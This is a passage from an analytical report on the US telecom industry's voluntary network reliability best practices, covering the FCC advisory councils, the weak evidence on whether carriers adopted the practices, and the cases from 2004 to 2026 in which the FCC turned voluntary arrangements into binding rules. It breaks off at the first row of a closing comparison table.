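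Each council's theme affected what it added. Interoperability, the theme after the Telecommunications Act of 1996, remained one of the catalogue's main categories. The year 2000 problem has no category in Rauscher's breakdown, and advice on it would have been of little use after the date passed. The fifth council worked on packet switching, and one of the entries it was the last to edit covers giving emergency traffic priority in packet networks. The sixth council's security practices covered subjects far from telephone engineering, such as outdoor lighting, landscaping and barriers that keep one vehicle from following another through a gate.

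The seventh council returned to reliability, this time for wireless and data networks. NRIC's *Focus Group 3 Final Report* (2005) proposed 51 new practices for wireless networks, 45 for public data networks, and changes to 41 existing practices. According to ATIS, the councils had written more than 800 practices by the end of 2005, and CSRIC has added more than 200 since 2007.

Much of what CSRIC added came from revising the cybersecurity entries, which dated from 2004. *Cyber Security Best Practices* (Agcaoili and Toretti, 2011) describes the revision, which took their working group more than nine months. Five subgroups each covered a part of the industry, such as wireless or older telephone services, and four others covered subjects that applied across the industry, such as encryption and incident response. The group began with 187 entries and finished with 397. Of these, 41 percent were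 new, 41 percent were modified, and 18 percent were unchanged.

By those percentages, the group modified or left unchanged about 234 entries, more than the 187 it started with, so it must have split some old entries or counted them more than once. It also retired some old entries. For older telephone services, it replaced the existing practices on several kinds of equipment, including the signaling computers, with new ones.

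The revision also shows how far the catalogue had fallen behind. The wireless subgroup wrote 47 new practices and found only five old ones to keep or modify. Since the last edition, smartphones had spread and carriers had begun putting small cellular base stations in people's homes. The councils took seven years to revise their advice, even though they could do so without the notice and comment that a rule requires.

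### The argument against mandates

ATIS holds that the FCC should not make the practices compulsory. Its website and the 2003 public safety report, which ATIS helped to write, make largely the same case. It has five premises:

1. **Purpose.** The experts wrote the practices as guidance, so a mandate is "not consistent with their intent".
2. **Fit.** Networks, old and new, differ too much for anyone to draw up one list of compulsory practices.
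3. **Knowledge.** To decide on a practice, someone has to understand how it would affect a company's systems, customers and costs, and that is a job for the company.
4. **Price.** Mandates would limit the combinations of price and quality that companies can offer.
5. **Cooperation.** Companies lend their experts voluntarily. If regulators or courts turned the results into obligations, companies might stop.

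The first premise is true of the texts, but it is not a reason against a rule on the same subject, because the FCC can write the rule in its own words. It would have to do so for many entries, since an order to "consider" something achieves very little. When the FCC based a 911 rule on several of the practices in 2013, it added what it called "clarity and specific guidance" about how to carry them out.

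Some practices suit only some companies. Entry 572, for example, suggests using the switches that serve telephone operators as a backup for 911, which doesn't help a carrier without such switches. But probably every carrier should have a list of emergency contacts. The priority levels also weaken the claim that nobody can identify generally important practices, since CSRIC's working group had to judge which ones matter to networks of every size.

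The premise about knowledge is strongest where an entry prescribes a design. A regulator is badly placed to choose between a fiber ring and a standby route for a particular town, and the choice costs money. The public safety group expected that the customer, usually a government agency, would end up paying for most changes. But a regulator doesn't need to know which design is cheapest to find out whether one cable cut would disable every 911 circuit.

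The premise about price is more convincing for services that customers choose than for 911, because a caller in an emergency cannot compare the reliability of the cables that serve the call center.

Some evidence supports the premise about cooperation. The seventh council's groups on wireless and data networks put in about 4,900 hours of meetings. In their final presentation, they wrote that "Interest waned at the end" and that participants had voiced concerns about regulation. They also described the groups as a safe place for companies to send experts to talk openly. But the feared general withdrawal has not happened. CSRIC kept meeting after the 2013 rule, and the FCC has renewed it several times since.

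Participants who fear regulation can also stay and write weaker entries. The seventh council added "consider" to entry 566. No record ties that edit to the concerns about regulation, and the editors may have wanted to allow for places where no second route exists. The change still made it harder for the FCC to find out whether carriers were protecting their 911 circuits voluntarily, which it would need to know before deciding that a rule was unnecessary.

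## 1993 to 2024: what is known about adoption

In July 1994 the FCC began requiring carriers to evaluate the first council's best practices in their final outage reports. According to *Telephone Service Outage Reporting Requirements Strengthened* (FCC, 1994), the agency planned to analyze the reports to find out whether carriers were implementing the practices and whether the practices reduced outages. It also expected the requirement to make carriers aware of the practices, since they would have to look them up to complete the form.

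### A compulsory report on voluntary practices

If a carrier installs new software without testing it and a switch serving 40,000 customers goes down for an hour, the carrier must include the best practice on testing in its final report, even though no rule required it to run the test.

The FCC therefore received written statements about particular practices and failures. These statements are a poor measure of adoption, because carriers file reports only after large failures, and most failures fall below the reporting threshold. A carrier that has no large failure files no report, whether or not it follows the practices.

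The carrier also judges its own conduct. It may not want to admit that it ignored well-known advice, especially because the NRSC passed the reports on to its competitors. But sometimes admitting this is less embarrassing than the alternative, as when AT&T blamed its staff rather than its systems for the 1991 New York failure.

### The surveys of 1995

A survey can also reach carriers that have had no outage. By the middle of 1996, the council had apparently surveyed carriers about adoption. Scoggin (1996) described the survey secondhand, from a description on the FCC's website, in *On another topic*, a message to a mailing list for internet network operators. Scoggin worked for Delmarva Power, an electric utility that was starting a carrier business. According to Scoggin, the council asked carriers which practices they had adopted, how fully they had implemented them and whether they considered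 them cost-effective. The FCC's Office of Engineering and Technology then reported the results.

Scoggin was still trying to get the original report from the FCC and gave no percentages. The message also puts the survey five years after the practices, although the council had published the first of them only three years earlier, so other details may be wrong too.

The question about cost would have been especially useful. The FCC could have publicized a practice that most carriers had skipped because they didn't know about it, but publicity would have done little if they had skipped it because it cost more than it saved them.

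For its other surveys of the period, the council had Bellcore collect the data for all its task groups. Bellcore signed a nondisclosure agreement, treated carriers' answers as proprietary and removed the companies' names before passing on the results. The Outage Reporting and Customer Notification Team received only summaries for each segment of the industry, even though it had written the questions.

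The council had approached the largest companies, which together served over 90 percent of subscribers in each segment, and only three refused to name a contact. Bellcore sent the team's questionnaire to the contacts in April 1995 and extended the deadline from the end of that month to the end of August. The replies were uneven:

| Segment | Companies with a contact | Completed questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
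| Local carriers | 13 | 13 |
| Long-distance carriers | 6 | 5 |
| Wireless | 18 | 12 |
| Satellite | 9 | 7 |
| Cable television | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 55 | 39 |

The questionnaire covered how companies monitored their networks, analyzed failures and notified customers. It did not cover the best practices in general, but a few answers bear on their adoption. Local and long-distance carriers shared outage information with one another, as the first council had wanted, while cellular carriers generally shared it with no one beyond their corporate parents. Pooled answers are enough to reveal this gap because it affects a whole segment of the industry.

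They are much less useful for finding a company that lags behind. Suppose 10 of the 13 local carriers had said that they put their 911 circuits on separate routes. The other three might have served 2 percent of the country's telephone lines or half of them, and a city in their territory could not have found out that its carrier was one of the three.

Another team asked for far more detail about outages. In the Network Reliability Council's *Data Request Questionnaires*, it asked local carriers to list every unplanned total failure of a switch that lasted five minutes or more in 1993 and 1994, and to give the switch, the number of lines affected and a code for the cause. Four of the codes were for procedural errors, meaning mistakes in carrying out or documenting work, and they distinguished the carrier's mistakes from its vendors'. There was no code for a best practice that the carrier had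 not applied. The covering letter included a promise that the team would use the data "on an industry basis and not by company".

If the adoption survey went through Bellcore like the others, Bellcore had the data to test whether companies that followed a practice had fewer of the failures it was meant to prevent. It could have compared each company's answers with that company's outages. Nobody could do this from the pooled results. But the promise of confidentiality probably helped bring in nearly all the large companies. Some might have refused, or answered less frankly, if the FCC or their customers could see their names.

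### Later council surveys

The councils continued to ask companies about the practices. In 2000 the FCC told the fifth council to report on how much carriers were using them. The seventh council had instructions to survey wireless and data companies on how effective the practices were. Answers to that question wouldn't measure use, since a company may not have adopted a practice it approves of and may follow one it thinks is pointless.

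In its final presentation of October 2005, the seventh council's group on wireless and data networks compared the number of respondents to its survey with the numbers for the fourth and fifth councils' surveys. NRIC called the result "Good" and pointed to a 52 percent increase, but the presentation doesn't include any of the answers. The chart's scale stops at 40 respondents, so if the increase was over the fifth council's survey, that survey had at most about 26. By comparison, more than 50 experts had worked on the wireless practices alone, although a single survey respondent may have answered for a whole company.

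The same council also reviewed the practices on emergency communications. It described the method in the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council's *Effectiveness of Best Practices for Emergency Communications* (2005):

1. **Selection.** The focus group searched the catalogue for keywords related to 911 and public safety, and found 58 practices. It left out broader practices that also affect emergency calls, such as those on power or software.
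2. **Evaluation.** Subgroups judged each practice by how widely and how often companies implemented it, how much it contributed to emergency communications, and whether it was technically feasible for its cost.
3. **Rating.** The full group rated each practice as effective, as effective but in need of some change, or as no longer effective, in which case it recommended deletion.

The evaluation's first criterion is adoption, so the group must have had some idea of how many companies followed each practice. But it combined adoption with benefit and cost in a single rating. A practice rated "effective" could be one that nearly every company follows and that helps a little, or one that few follow and that helps a great deal. The FCC would want to respond differently to these cases, because a rule would change much only in the second.

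The scale also had no rating for practices that had never worked, since its lowest was "no longer effective". This may be reasonable for practices that experts had chosen because they worked, but it means the review could not have shown that the experts had chosen badly. The group presented these results as interim, did not give the number of practices in each category, and planned to report again in December.

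No outside party checked any of these exercises. In the surveys, companies described their own conduct, and in the 2005 review, a council group rated practices the councils had written. Participants in the seventh council were worried about regulation at the time, which gave them a reason to report that the voluntary system was working well.

### Outages from 1993 to 2000

In its *Annual Report 2000*, the Network Reliability Steering Committee used outage reports from January 1993 onward to calculate how fast different kinds of outage were increasing on wireline networks. The last column shows those rates compounded over the seven years from 1993 to 2000.

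| Kind of outage | Increase per year | Implied increase, 1993 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| All reported outages | 2.2% | 16% |
| Root cause a procedural error | 8% | 71% |
| Signaling | 11% | 108% |
| Power in switching offices | 14% | 150% |
| Digital cross-connects | 21% | 280% |

An outage can be counted in more than one row, because a procedural error can cause a power failure. The total grew slowly because cable damage and local switch failures had each fallen to their second-lowest frequency on record. Together, these had historically made up more than 60 percent of all outages. Power failures in switching offices, like the one in New York nine years earlier, had reached their highest frequency on record.

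In a letter introducing the report, the committee's chair, P.J. Aduskevicz, repeated a warning from the year before that "a large, and unfortunately increasing, number of incidents" could be traced each year to a failure to apply best practices. Aduskevicz urged every carrier and vendor to read the committee's documents on the subject, including one on reducing procedural errors.

The warning deserves some weight because the committee's members, who included AT&T, Verizon, SBC, BellSouth and Qwest, had little to gain from announcing that the industry was ignoring its own advice. But Aduskevicz gave no figure, and an increasing number is hard to interpret without one. Carriers may have become less careful. The number would also have risen if carriers had applied the practices as often as before while total outages grew. It could even have risen because the councils kept adding practices, which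 gave anyone analyzing an outage more of them to find missing.

Rauscher, vice chair of the same committee, was more positive in the 2003 conference talk, concluding, "When implemented, Best Practices are effective". Rauscher supported this by showing that carriers had reported between 28 and 55 outages in every quarter from the start of 1993 to the third quarter of 2001, while the number of telephone lines and calls had grown considerably. The network was therefore having fewer large outages for its size.

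That comparison doesn't hold for procedural errors, the kind of failure that best practices should be good at preventing. The scale of Rauscher's chart ends at 70 percent above the 1993 level, so neither lines nor calls can have grown by more than that by 2000. Outages from procedural errors grew by about 71 percent, at least roughly as fast as the network. Outages involving signaling, power and cross-connects grew even faster.

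It is also unclear whether the practices caused the overall improvement. Carriers were buying newer switches and laying cable in rings during these years, partly for reasons unrelated to the practices. To isolate the effect of the practices, Rauscher would have needed to compare carriers that applied them with carriers that did not.

Rauscher's claim and Aduskevicz's warning are compatible. If the practices work but carriers often fail to apply them, many outages will trace back to skipped practices. But the same pattern can appear when a practice has no effect.

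### Why the adoption rate matters

Suppose a best practice calls for testing each software upgrade in a laboratory before installing it. Carriers install 10,000 upgrades in a year, and 100 of these lead to outages. Investigators find that in 30 of the 100 cases the carrier had not run the test. Whether that 30 percent share is strong evidence for testing depends on how many of the 10,000 upgrades carriers tested.

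If carriers tested 9,000 of the 10,000 upgrades, the 70 outages that followed a test give a failure rate of 0.78 percent, and the other 30 give a rate of 3 percent for the 1,000 untested upgrades. Untested upgrades were then about 3.9 times as likely to fail. If carriers tested only 7,000, both rates are 1 percent, and testing made no visible difference.

In general, if *s* is the share of outages that occurred without the practice and *a* is the share of all upgrades on which carriers applied it, then the practice cuts the risk by a factor of

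*R* = [*s* / (1 − *a*)] ÷ [(1 − *s*) / *a*].

With *s* fixed at 30 percent, the factor varies widely:

| Upgrades tested (*a*) | Failure rate if tested | Failure rate if untested | Factor (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.74% | 6.0% | 8.1 |
| 90% | 0.78% | 3.0% | 3.9 |
| 70% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4 |

In the last row, tested upgrades fail more than twice as often as untested ones. That could happen if carriers saved their laboratory time for the riskiest upgrades. Testing could also look more effective than it is, since a carrier that tests everything is probably careful in other ways that prevent failures. So even if the adoption rate were known, it would not show whether testing works unless the tested and untested upgrades were otherwise similar.

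Investigators may be able to rerun a failed upgrade in a laboratory and see it fail again, which is good evidence that a test would have prevented the outage. Without that work, the fact that a test was skipped does not show that running it would have helped. AT&T's tests missed the flaw behind the January 1990 failure, but if AT&T had skipped them, an investigator might well have blamed the outage on the missing tests.

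Aduskevicz gave no share of outages for the practices as a whole, and the council surveys produced no adoption rate that could be compared with one. Internet routing security is a partial exception, because public records show which networks have registered their addresses. The industry's outage figures also had gaps. In 2010, ATIS still listed as work in progress the task of normalizing its reliability metrics so that they could be compared across networks or years.

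### The AT&T outage of February 2024

Mistakes made while changing a working network continued to cause problems after 2000. The FCC became concerned about a rise in reports of outages during planned maintenance, so the NRSC studied outages linked to procedures. According to ATIS, the FCC's reporting system gained new cause codes after the study. More precise codes help identify what went wrong, but the reports still cover only failures.

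On February 22, 2024, AT&T's mobile network failed for at least 12 hours, affecting users in all 50 states, Washington, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau investigated. It concluded that AT&T could probably have prevented the outage or reduced its effects by following practices that the FCC's own councils had recommended. It listed six of them that November, in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024):

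| Entry | What the carrier should do | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|
| 418 | Have a documented plan for backing out of maintenance work | "where appropriate" |
| 559 | Try upgrades and new commands in a laboratory that simulates the network | "should consider" |
| 574 | Monitor and manage the 911 network so as to restore service quickly | "where available" |
| 590 | Write step-by-step procedures for changes to core equipment, and review them | "as appropriate" |
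| 615 | Check complex configuration changes before committing them, and test afterward | none |
| 5196 | Make sure contractors and suppliers' staff follow the current procedures | none |

The Bureau noted that all six practices had been in place for almost a decade or more. If the entry numbers follow ATIS's key, three of them were last edited by the third CSRIC (2011 to 2013) and the other three by earlier councils.

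Qualifying words, such as "consider" in entry 559, make it harder to say what AT&T failed to do. The Bureau evidently read the entries as advice to run the test and prepare the plan, which was surely the intent. Compliance with entries 615 and 5196 is easier to judge, because a carrier's records should show whether it checked a change and whether contractors followed the procedure.

The finding also covers only one carrier, and one that failed. With around a thousand practices on the list, an investigator can usually find some that a carrier neglected before a large outage. The Bureau's case is stronger than that, because the ones AT&T neglected bear directly on the Bureau's concern that errors in network changes were going live unchecked. But it doesn't show whether AT&T was unusually careless. Other carriers may have been skipping the same checks for years without an outage, and the FCC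 would need their adoption rates to find out.

In the November notice, the Bureau reminded all carriers of the six practices and encouraged their adoption "where appropriate". It emphasized peer review and management approval. In recent outages, the absence of these steps had let errors pass from development into live networks. The notice imposed no obligations on anyone, including AT&T. Twelve years earlier, FCC staff had reached a similar conclusion about a series of 911 outages, and the FCC then adopted a binding rule.

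The FCC more often responded with a reminder. The FCC (2019) described issuing several such notices after major outages, each pointing to practices that would have helped. It kept the notices on a web page, along with some practices its staff had developed from the outages. *FCC Again Takes to Bully Pulpit to Urge Network Reliability Best Practices*, a law firm's commentary on a notice about "sunny day" outages, advised carriers that the Bureau's seven recommendations were a warning and had no enforceable effect, "at this time at least".

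A carrier that reads such a notice doesn't have to tell the FCC whether it changed anything. GAO found a similar weakness in a separate voluntary framework, under which wireless companies had agreed on steps to keep their networks running in emergencies. GAO said the FCC's oversight of the industry's actions was limited. It called for more robust measures and a better monitoring plan, so that the FCC could tell whether the framework worked and decide whether to go further.

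## 2004 to 2022: when voluntary practice became a binding rule

The FCC has usually responded to large outages with reminders, but at least four times between 2004 and 2022 it made a voluntary arrangement mandatory. These rules covered outage reports, backup power, 911 networks and cooperation between wireless carriers in disasters, though the backup-power rule never took effect.

### 2004: outage reports from wireless carriers

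At the end of 2003 the country had 158.8 million wireless subscribers and 181.4 million wireline users, but the 1992 outage rule still did not cover wireless carriers. The attacks of September 11, 2001 had shown why this mattered, as several wireless networks became overloaded and some rescue workers used messengers when their communications failed.

The FCC first tried to fill the gap through the council's voluntary reporting trial, which began in 1999. Under the sixth council, 28 companies were asked to report their outages each month or confirm that they had none. According to the FCC, an average of 17.5 companies, or 63 percent, did so. Participation rose to 82 percent in the third quarter of 2003 and fell to 69 percent in the fourth. When a company did not reply, there was no way to tell from the trial whether its network had run without an outage or failed badly.

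The eCommerce and Telecommunications User Group, which represented business customers, judged the trial a failure. The organizers had removed identifying details from the reports, and companies did not have to say whether an outage involved wireless or satellite service, so nobody could use the reports to tell how reliable either kind of network was.

In February 2004 the FCC proposed to require wireless and satellite companies to report outages. ATIS (2004) replied that the existing approach had worked well and that a new scheme, the Industry-Led Outage Reporting Initiative, should continue. Companies would report voluntarily to a national coordinating center, which would remove their names before passing the reports on. Wireless carriers added that competition already gave them a strong reason to study their failures. CTIA, their trade association, said that compulsory reports had produced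 fewer than 5 percent of the best practices.

The FCC found little evidence that the new scheme was working. Several companies had said the scheme was already supplying the agency with outage reports, but the FCC had received none, and the organizers had asked an FCC employee to leave a meeting. ATIS named 53 participants in the scheme and two related committees, of which 33 were telecommunications providers. The FCC compared those 33 with the 4,748 carriers that had filed a compulsory form the year before, and put participation below 1 percent. That comparison is too harsh, since it counts a tiny reseller the same as Verizon, and the 33 may have served most of the country's customers. But ATIS did not say which of them had filed any reports.

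The FCC also disputed CTIA's figure of 5 percent. It said the first council had based its 175 practices on outage data, including the compulsory reports. Later teams had studied rising trends in the reports and added 29 practices on cable damage, 26 on procedural errors and three on timing faults. Together these make 233 of the 777 practices then on the list, or 30 percent, although the first council had also used other industry data. The FCC knew of no practice that had come from the voluntary wireless trials.

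New York City and two associations of local governments explained why better organization would not solve the problem. A company that reports an outage pays for the work and risks bad publicity, while most of the benefit goes to other companies and the public. Each company therefore does best if the others report and it does not. The Department of Homeland Security would accept a voluntary system only with an "absolute commitment" from every carrier to report fully. No trade association could make that commitment for companies outside its membership or companies that did not yet exist.

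In August 2004 the FCC extended the rule to wireless, satellite and cable companies. They had to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and potentially affected 900,000 user-minutes, the number of users multiplied by the minutes without service. An outage affecting 30,000 users for 30 minutes meets the threshold, as does one affecting 10,000 users for 90 minutes. A company had to send a brief notice within two hours of discovering the outage, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within 30 days. The final report had to say whether a lack of separate routes or duplicate equipment had contributed.

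The industry did win one large concession, which was that outage reports became confidential. They had been public since 1992, and in its own proposal the FCC had credited this openness with helping companies learn from one another's failures. The FCC changed the policy after the Department of Homeland Security warned that attackers could use the reports and carriers complained that competitors were quoting them in advertisements. It therefore gained information from many more companies, but a carrier could no longer look up a competitor's report to check whether its own network used the same faulty equipment.

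The rule has lasted, and the FCC (2012) extended it to internet telephone companies because, without reports, it could not tell whether they were meeting their duty to provide 911. According to the FCC's *Amendments to the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications*, the agency took until 2015 to dispose of seven petitions against the 2004 rules.

### 2007: backup power after Hurricane Katrina

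In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina knocked out hundreds of cell towers and other cell sites on the Gulf Coast, as HeraldNet's *FCC, cell companies clash over rules on towers' backup power* recounts. The FCC appointed an independent panel, which found that many had failed because they lost electricity. The councils had already advised, in entry 5058 of their list, that batteries, generators or similar systems should support all critical facilities. The entry's number dates its last edit by a council to 2005 or earlier.

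The panel recommended that each part of the industry write a checklist for disasters, using the councils' best practices. The FCC agreed in its *Recommendations of the Independent Panel Reviewing the Impact of Hurricane Katrina* (2007) and kept the checklists voluntary. It also refused to make companies report on their networks' condition during disasters, because they had supplied the information it needed during Katrina without a rule. But the FCC did require backup power, after testimony to the panel had shown that the industry was not adequately prepared for a storm of Katrina's size.

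Under the first version of the rule, local and wireless carriers "must have" an emergency power source for equipment that normally ran on commercial power. The next sentence used the language of a best practice, that carriers "should maintain" at least 24 hours of power in central offices, the buildings that house switches, and eight hours at cell sites, according to the text published by the FCC. The rule exempted small local carriers, and wireless carriers that were not nationwide and had no more than 500,000 subscribers.

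Entry 5058 had let each company decide which facilities were critical and how long their batteries should last. The binding rule covered most of the country's roughly 200,000 cell sites. Industry officials predicted it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to RCR Wireless' *CTIA files suit against backup-power requirements* (2007). They also objected that zoning rules and the structure of some sites made it impossible to add batteries or generators, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Court keeps cell tower backup rules on hold*.

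The rule then failed in stages:

1. **August 2007.** CTIA asked the FCC to suspend the rule. The FCC (2007) postponed it to October to consider the request.
2. **October 2007.** The FCC revised the rule and added exemptions for particular sites, but carriers would have to document them.
3. **November 2007 to February 2008.** CTIA sued in the federal appeals court in Washington, which put the rule on hold.
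4. **July 2008.** The court declined to decide the case yet. The rule could not take effect until the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews the paperwork that agencies demand of the public, had approved it.
5. **Late 2008.** OMB refused, and the FCC told the court that it meant to write a new rule.
6. **July 2009.** The court vacated the old rule.

The carriers had argued in court that the FCC lacked the authority, had not given them proper notice, and had made an arbitrary decision, according to the D.C. Circuit's *CTIA-The Wireless Ass'n*. The court never ruled on any of these arguments.

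OMB's objections concerned the paperwork. The Benton Institute's *Regulators hang up on cell tower backup rules* reported OMB's complaint that the FCC had not asked for public comment first. OMB also said the FCC had not shown that the information would be useful, or that the agency had enough staff to read the hundreds of thousands of pages the industry expected to file. The FCC could have overruled OMB, as Ziegler (2008) pointed out, but would then have had to face CTIA's lawsuit.

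The exemptions contributed to this result. Some cell sites cannot hold eight hours of batteries, and best practices allow for them with wording such as "where feasible". Once the FCC made the practice binding, it had to find out which sites qualified for an exemption, and that required more paperwork than OMB would accept.

### 2013: the 911 networks

On June 29, 2012, a derecho (a fast-moving line of thunderstorms with very high winds) crossed the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic. At least 77 emergency call centers, serving more than 3.6 million people in six states, lost some part of their connection. Seventeen of them lost service completely. In Fairfax County, Virginia, 1.1 million people could not reach 911 for seven hours, and nearly 1,900 calls never arrived.

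In 2010, FCC staff warned carriers that many 911 outages came from a lack of separate routes and that carriers could have avoided them "at little expense". The FCC then asked the industry how reliable its networks were, and Verizon answered that they had "significant redundancy and other protective measures in place". Staff sent carriers a second reminder on June 6, 2012, just over three weeks before the storm.

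Staff investigated the storm using interviews with eight carriers and 28 call centers, and more than 500 confidential outage reports that the law required carriers to file. According to the FCC, Verizon did not fully know the routes of its critical circuits until well after those circuits had failed. Some of Verizon's generators worked in pairs, so if one failed, the other was useless, although entry 5281 advised against this arrangement. Monitoring links also failed, and carriers could not see which parts of their networks were down.

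Unlike the outage trends of the 1990s, the storm also allowed a comparison between carriers that had fully adopted voluntary recommendations and carriers that had not. Some call centers received calls over an older type of circuit, which a surge of calls can take out of service even though nothing has broken. In 2011, ATIS's reliability committee had published recommendations for preventing this. Two carriers that had adopted only some of them, or none, had trouble at three call centers, while carriers that had adopted all of them did better. This is some evidence that the advice worked, but two carriers are a very small sample, and the storm may have hit them harder.

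Carriers objected that the derecho was unusual and that they had since fixed the problems. They pointed to Hurricane Sandy in October 2012, when 911 service held up well. The FCC answered that forecasters had seen Sandy coming for days, and Verizon had started its emergency plan four days before landfall. It also said the problem was national, since 81 percent of reported 911 outages had happened outside the six states. Those states had somewhat more than their share of the outages, 19 percent with about 14 percent of the population, but a rule confined to them would have missed most of the failures.

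AT&T argued that competition already pushed carriers to follow best practices. The FCC thought this might hold for services sold to households and businesses, but most 911 call centers have little choice of provider and cannot see how well their provider protects their circuits.

### How the 911 certification works

In December 2013 the FCC adopted a certification rule that requires companies to attest each year that they follow certain practices or explain what they do instead. It applies to companies that deliver 911 calls or callers' locations directly to call centers, and to those that run the central offices serving those centers. It does not apply to a wireless carrier that only passes its customers' calls to such a company. Covered companies "shall take reasonable measures to provide reliable 911 service" in three areas (FCC, 2015).

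| Area | What the company certifies |
|---|---|
| Circuit diversity | In the past year it has checked the physical routes of its critical 911 circuits, labeled them in its records so that nobody moves them by mistake, and removed every single point of failure. |
| Backup power | Each central office that directly serves a call center has 24 hours of power at full load, or 72 hours if it contains a 911 tandem, the switch that routes emergency calls. The company tests the equipment as the manufacturer specifies, and no generator depends on another. |
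| Monitoring | In the past year it has checked the routes that carry data about the state of its network. The data travels from separate collection points over separate links to at least one control center. |

The rule removed much of the vagueness of entry 532, the best practice on checking routes. The company must check every year rather than "periodically", and a single route counts as a fault even if the company planned it. Verizon and Frontier had wanted to check every three years, but the FCC insisted on annual checks because carriers often rearrange their circuits.

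For each area the company has three possible answers:

1. **It has done everything listed.** The FCC then treats it as having taken reasonable measures, unless the certification proves to be false. The company files no supporting documents but must keep its records for two years.
2. **It has taken alternative measures.** It must describe them for each call center or office concerned and explain why they are enough.
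3. **The requirement does not apply to its network.** It must say why.

Companies can use alternative measures where the standard remedy is impossible. In remote parts of Alaska, for example, a community may have only one cable route. A company there can add a microwave or satellite link, or divide its 911 circuits among different pieces of equipment in the central office so that one failed part does not disable them all. FCC staff decide whether the measures are adequate, taking into account the geography, local laws and the level of service the call center has ordered. If they think the measures fall short, they first try to agree on a remedy with the company, and if that fails they can order one.

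A corporate officer with authority over the budget for the whole 911 network must sign the certification under penalty of perjury. AT&T wanted to let lower-ranking directors sign because they know more about local audits. The FCC refused because a director may know that a second route is missing but lack the budget to add it.

The FCC had considered several other designs. It decided against relying on reports alone because the ones it required in 2009, under another part of the Katrina order, were too general to show whether any particular network was reliable. It thought uniform engineering standards would not suit every network and routine inspections would cost too much. The emergency number association NENA suggested stricter standards for the riskiest places, but the FCC feared they would discourage investment in rural areas. The design it chose is close to what scholars call enforced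 self-regulation, in which the state enforces measures that companies largely choose themselves.

### The cost of checking

Carriers said that the FCC had underestimated the cost, but they also said that they already followed most of the practices. AT&T had permanent generators in 88 percent of its central offices, and Verizon had them in almost all of its offices, with fuel for 72 hours. The FCC lowered its estimate based on these statements, since a company spends little extra on something it already does. For the route checks, it assumed that companies were not yet auditing the circuits of half the country's 7,000 call centers. At 23 hours per center and $80 an hour, the missing checks would cost about $6.4 million a year. Verizon's figure of 40 hours would have raised that to $11.2 million. Including power and monitoring, the FCC estimated the total cost at about $9 million.

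It compared this with $9.1 million, the value that the Department of Transportation placed on saving one life. A study in Pennsylvania had found that when the call center received the caller's location automatically, 34 percent fewer cardiac patients died within 48 hours. The FCC extended this to the whole country and arrived at 4,142 lives a year. If storms deprived 1.25 percent of the population of the service for one week a year, the expected loss would be

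4,142 × 0.0125 × (1/52) ≈ 1 life.

AT&T objected that the study concerned location data, not reliability in disasters. The assumption about storms is also generous, since it implies that nearly 4 million people would lose the service for a week every year. The derecho affected 3.6 million people, many of them for only hours, and no rule would prevent every failure. On the other hand, cardiac cases made up less than 10 percent of emergency calls in the study, and losing 911 altogether is worse than losing the caller's location. The calculation makes it plausible that the rule was worth its cost, but it can't show by how much.

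The commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two. In October 2014 the FCC (2014) announced that OMB had approved the certification. The backup-power rule had failed at this stage. This time the FCC had guarded against a refusal by making the duty to take reasonable measures binding even if OMB did not approve the paperwork.

In 2015 the FCC relaxed the rule. The original version let companies propose alternatives to removing a single point of failure, but they still had to check and label their circuits. The change allowed alternatives to any part of the certification, including the checks, according to NPSTC, a federation of public safety organizations. Michael O'Rielly, one of the two commissioners who had voted against the rule, supported the change.

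### 2016 to 2022: wireless cooperation in disasters

The fourth conversion began with a promise that helped carriers avoid a rule. In 2013, after the derecho and Hurricane Sandy, the FCC proposed requiring wireless carriers to publish how many of their cell sites were working during a disaster. In April 2016 CTIA and five carriers (AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile, Sprint and U.S. Cellular) offered a voluntary framework. The carriers would let customers of a damaged network use theirs where technically feasible, lend one another equipment, and plan with local governments. They would also advise consumers on preparing for emergencies and support the publication of cell site outages by county. That December the FCC accepted the framework and dropped its proposal.

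The framework covered much of what the FCC had wanted in 1992, when it threatened to impose a mutual aid agreement. But the FCC had few ways to check that carriers honored the framework, which GAO criticized. After Hurricane Michael struck Florida in 2018, FCC staff blamed the slow recovery partly on inadequate roaming arrangements between carriers and poor coordination with power crews and local officials. A month after Hurricane Ida in August 2021, the FCC proposed to make the framework mandatory. CTIA and the large carriers replied that the framework was working and that its flexibility was worth keeping.

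The FCC adopted the rule in July 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* discusses it under its official name, the Mandatory Disaster Response Initiative. The rule binds every wireless carrier that runs its own network, including those that had never joined the framework. Carriers must also test their roaming arrangements every year and, if the FCC asks, report on how they performed in a disaster.

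The main duty is still qualified, as a voluntary promise would be. A carrier must offer "reasonable" roaming when it is technically feasible, and the carrier knows best what its network can handle. The yearly test makes feasibility easier to judge, because a carrier that connected a competitor's customers during the test would find it hard to claim months later that it could not.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

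The FCC has reduced the paperwork under some of these rules but has not repealed any that are in force. In September 2025 the FCC (2025) partly granted a petition from ATIS and clarified when companies that report to its separate disaster system may stop filing ordinary outage reports. Reporting to that system had been voluntary since 2007, when the FCC refused to require it, and became mandatory in 2024. In May 2026 the FCC (2026) simplified the requirements so that companies could put more effort into restoring service.

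The 911 rule changed more. In June 2026, the FCC's *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026) ended the annual certification. After an 18-month transition, companies will certify once and file again only if something material changes. The order also extended the rule to companies that carry and process 911 calls on newer internet-based networks, and let state and local 911 authorities see the certifications. Companies can still use alternative measures. The order did not change the rules on outage reports and disaster cooperation.

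Ending the annual filing saves work for companies with stable networks. But a company can only report a change it notices, and separate circuits can end up on the same route unnoticed, as ATIS found with its ten pairs. Under the new system, a company that does not keep checking its routes could go on relying on a certification that is no longer true.

### The four conversions compared

The times in this table run from the start of the voluntary trial or framework or, for the two best practices, from the latest possible date of a council's last edit. Those practices may be considerably older.

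| Rule | Trigger | From advice to rule | Form | Fate by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage reports, 2004 | September 11 attacks and a poor voluntary trial | 5 years | Duty to report | In force, and wider since 2012 |
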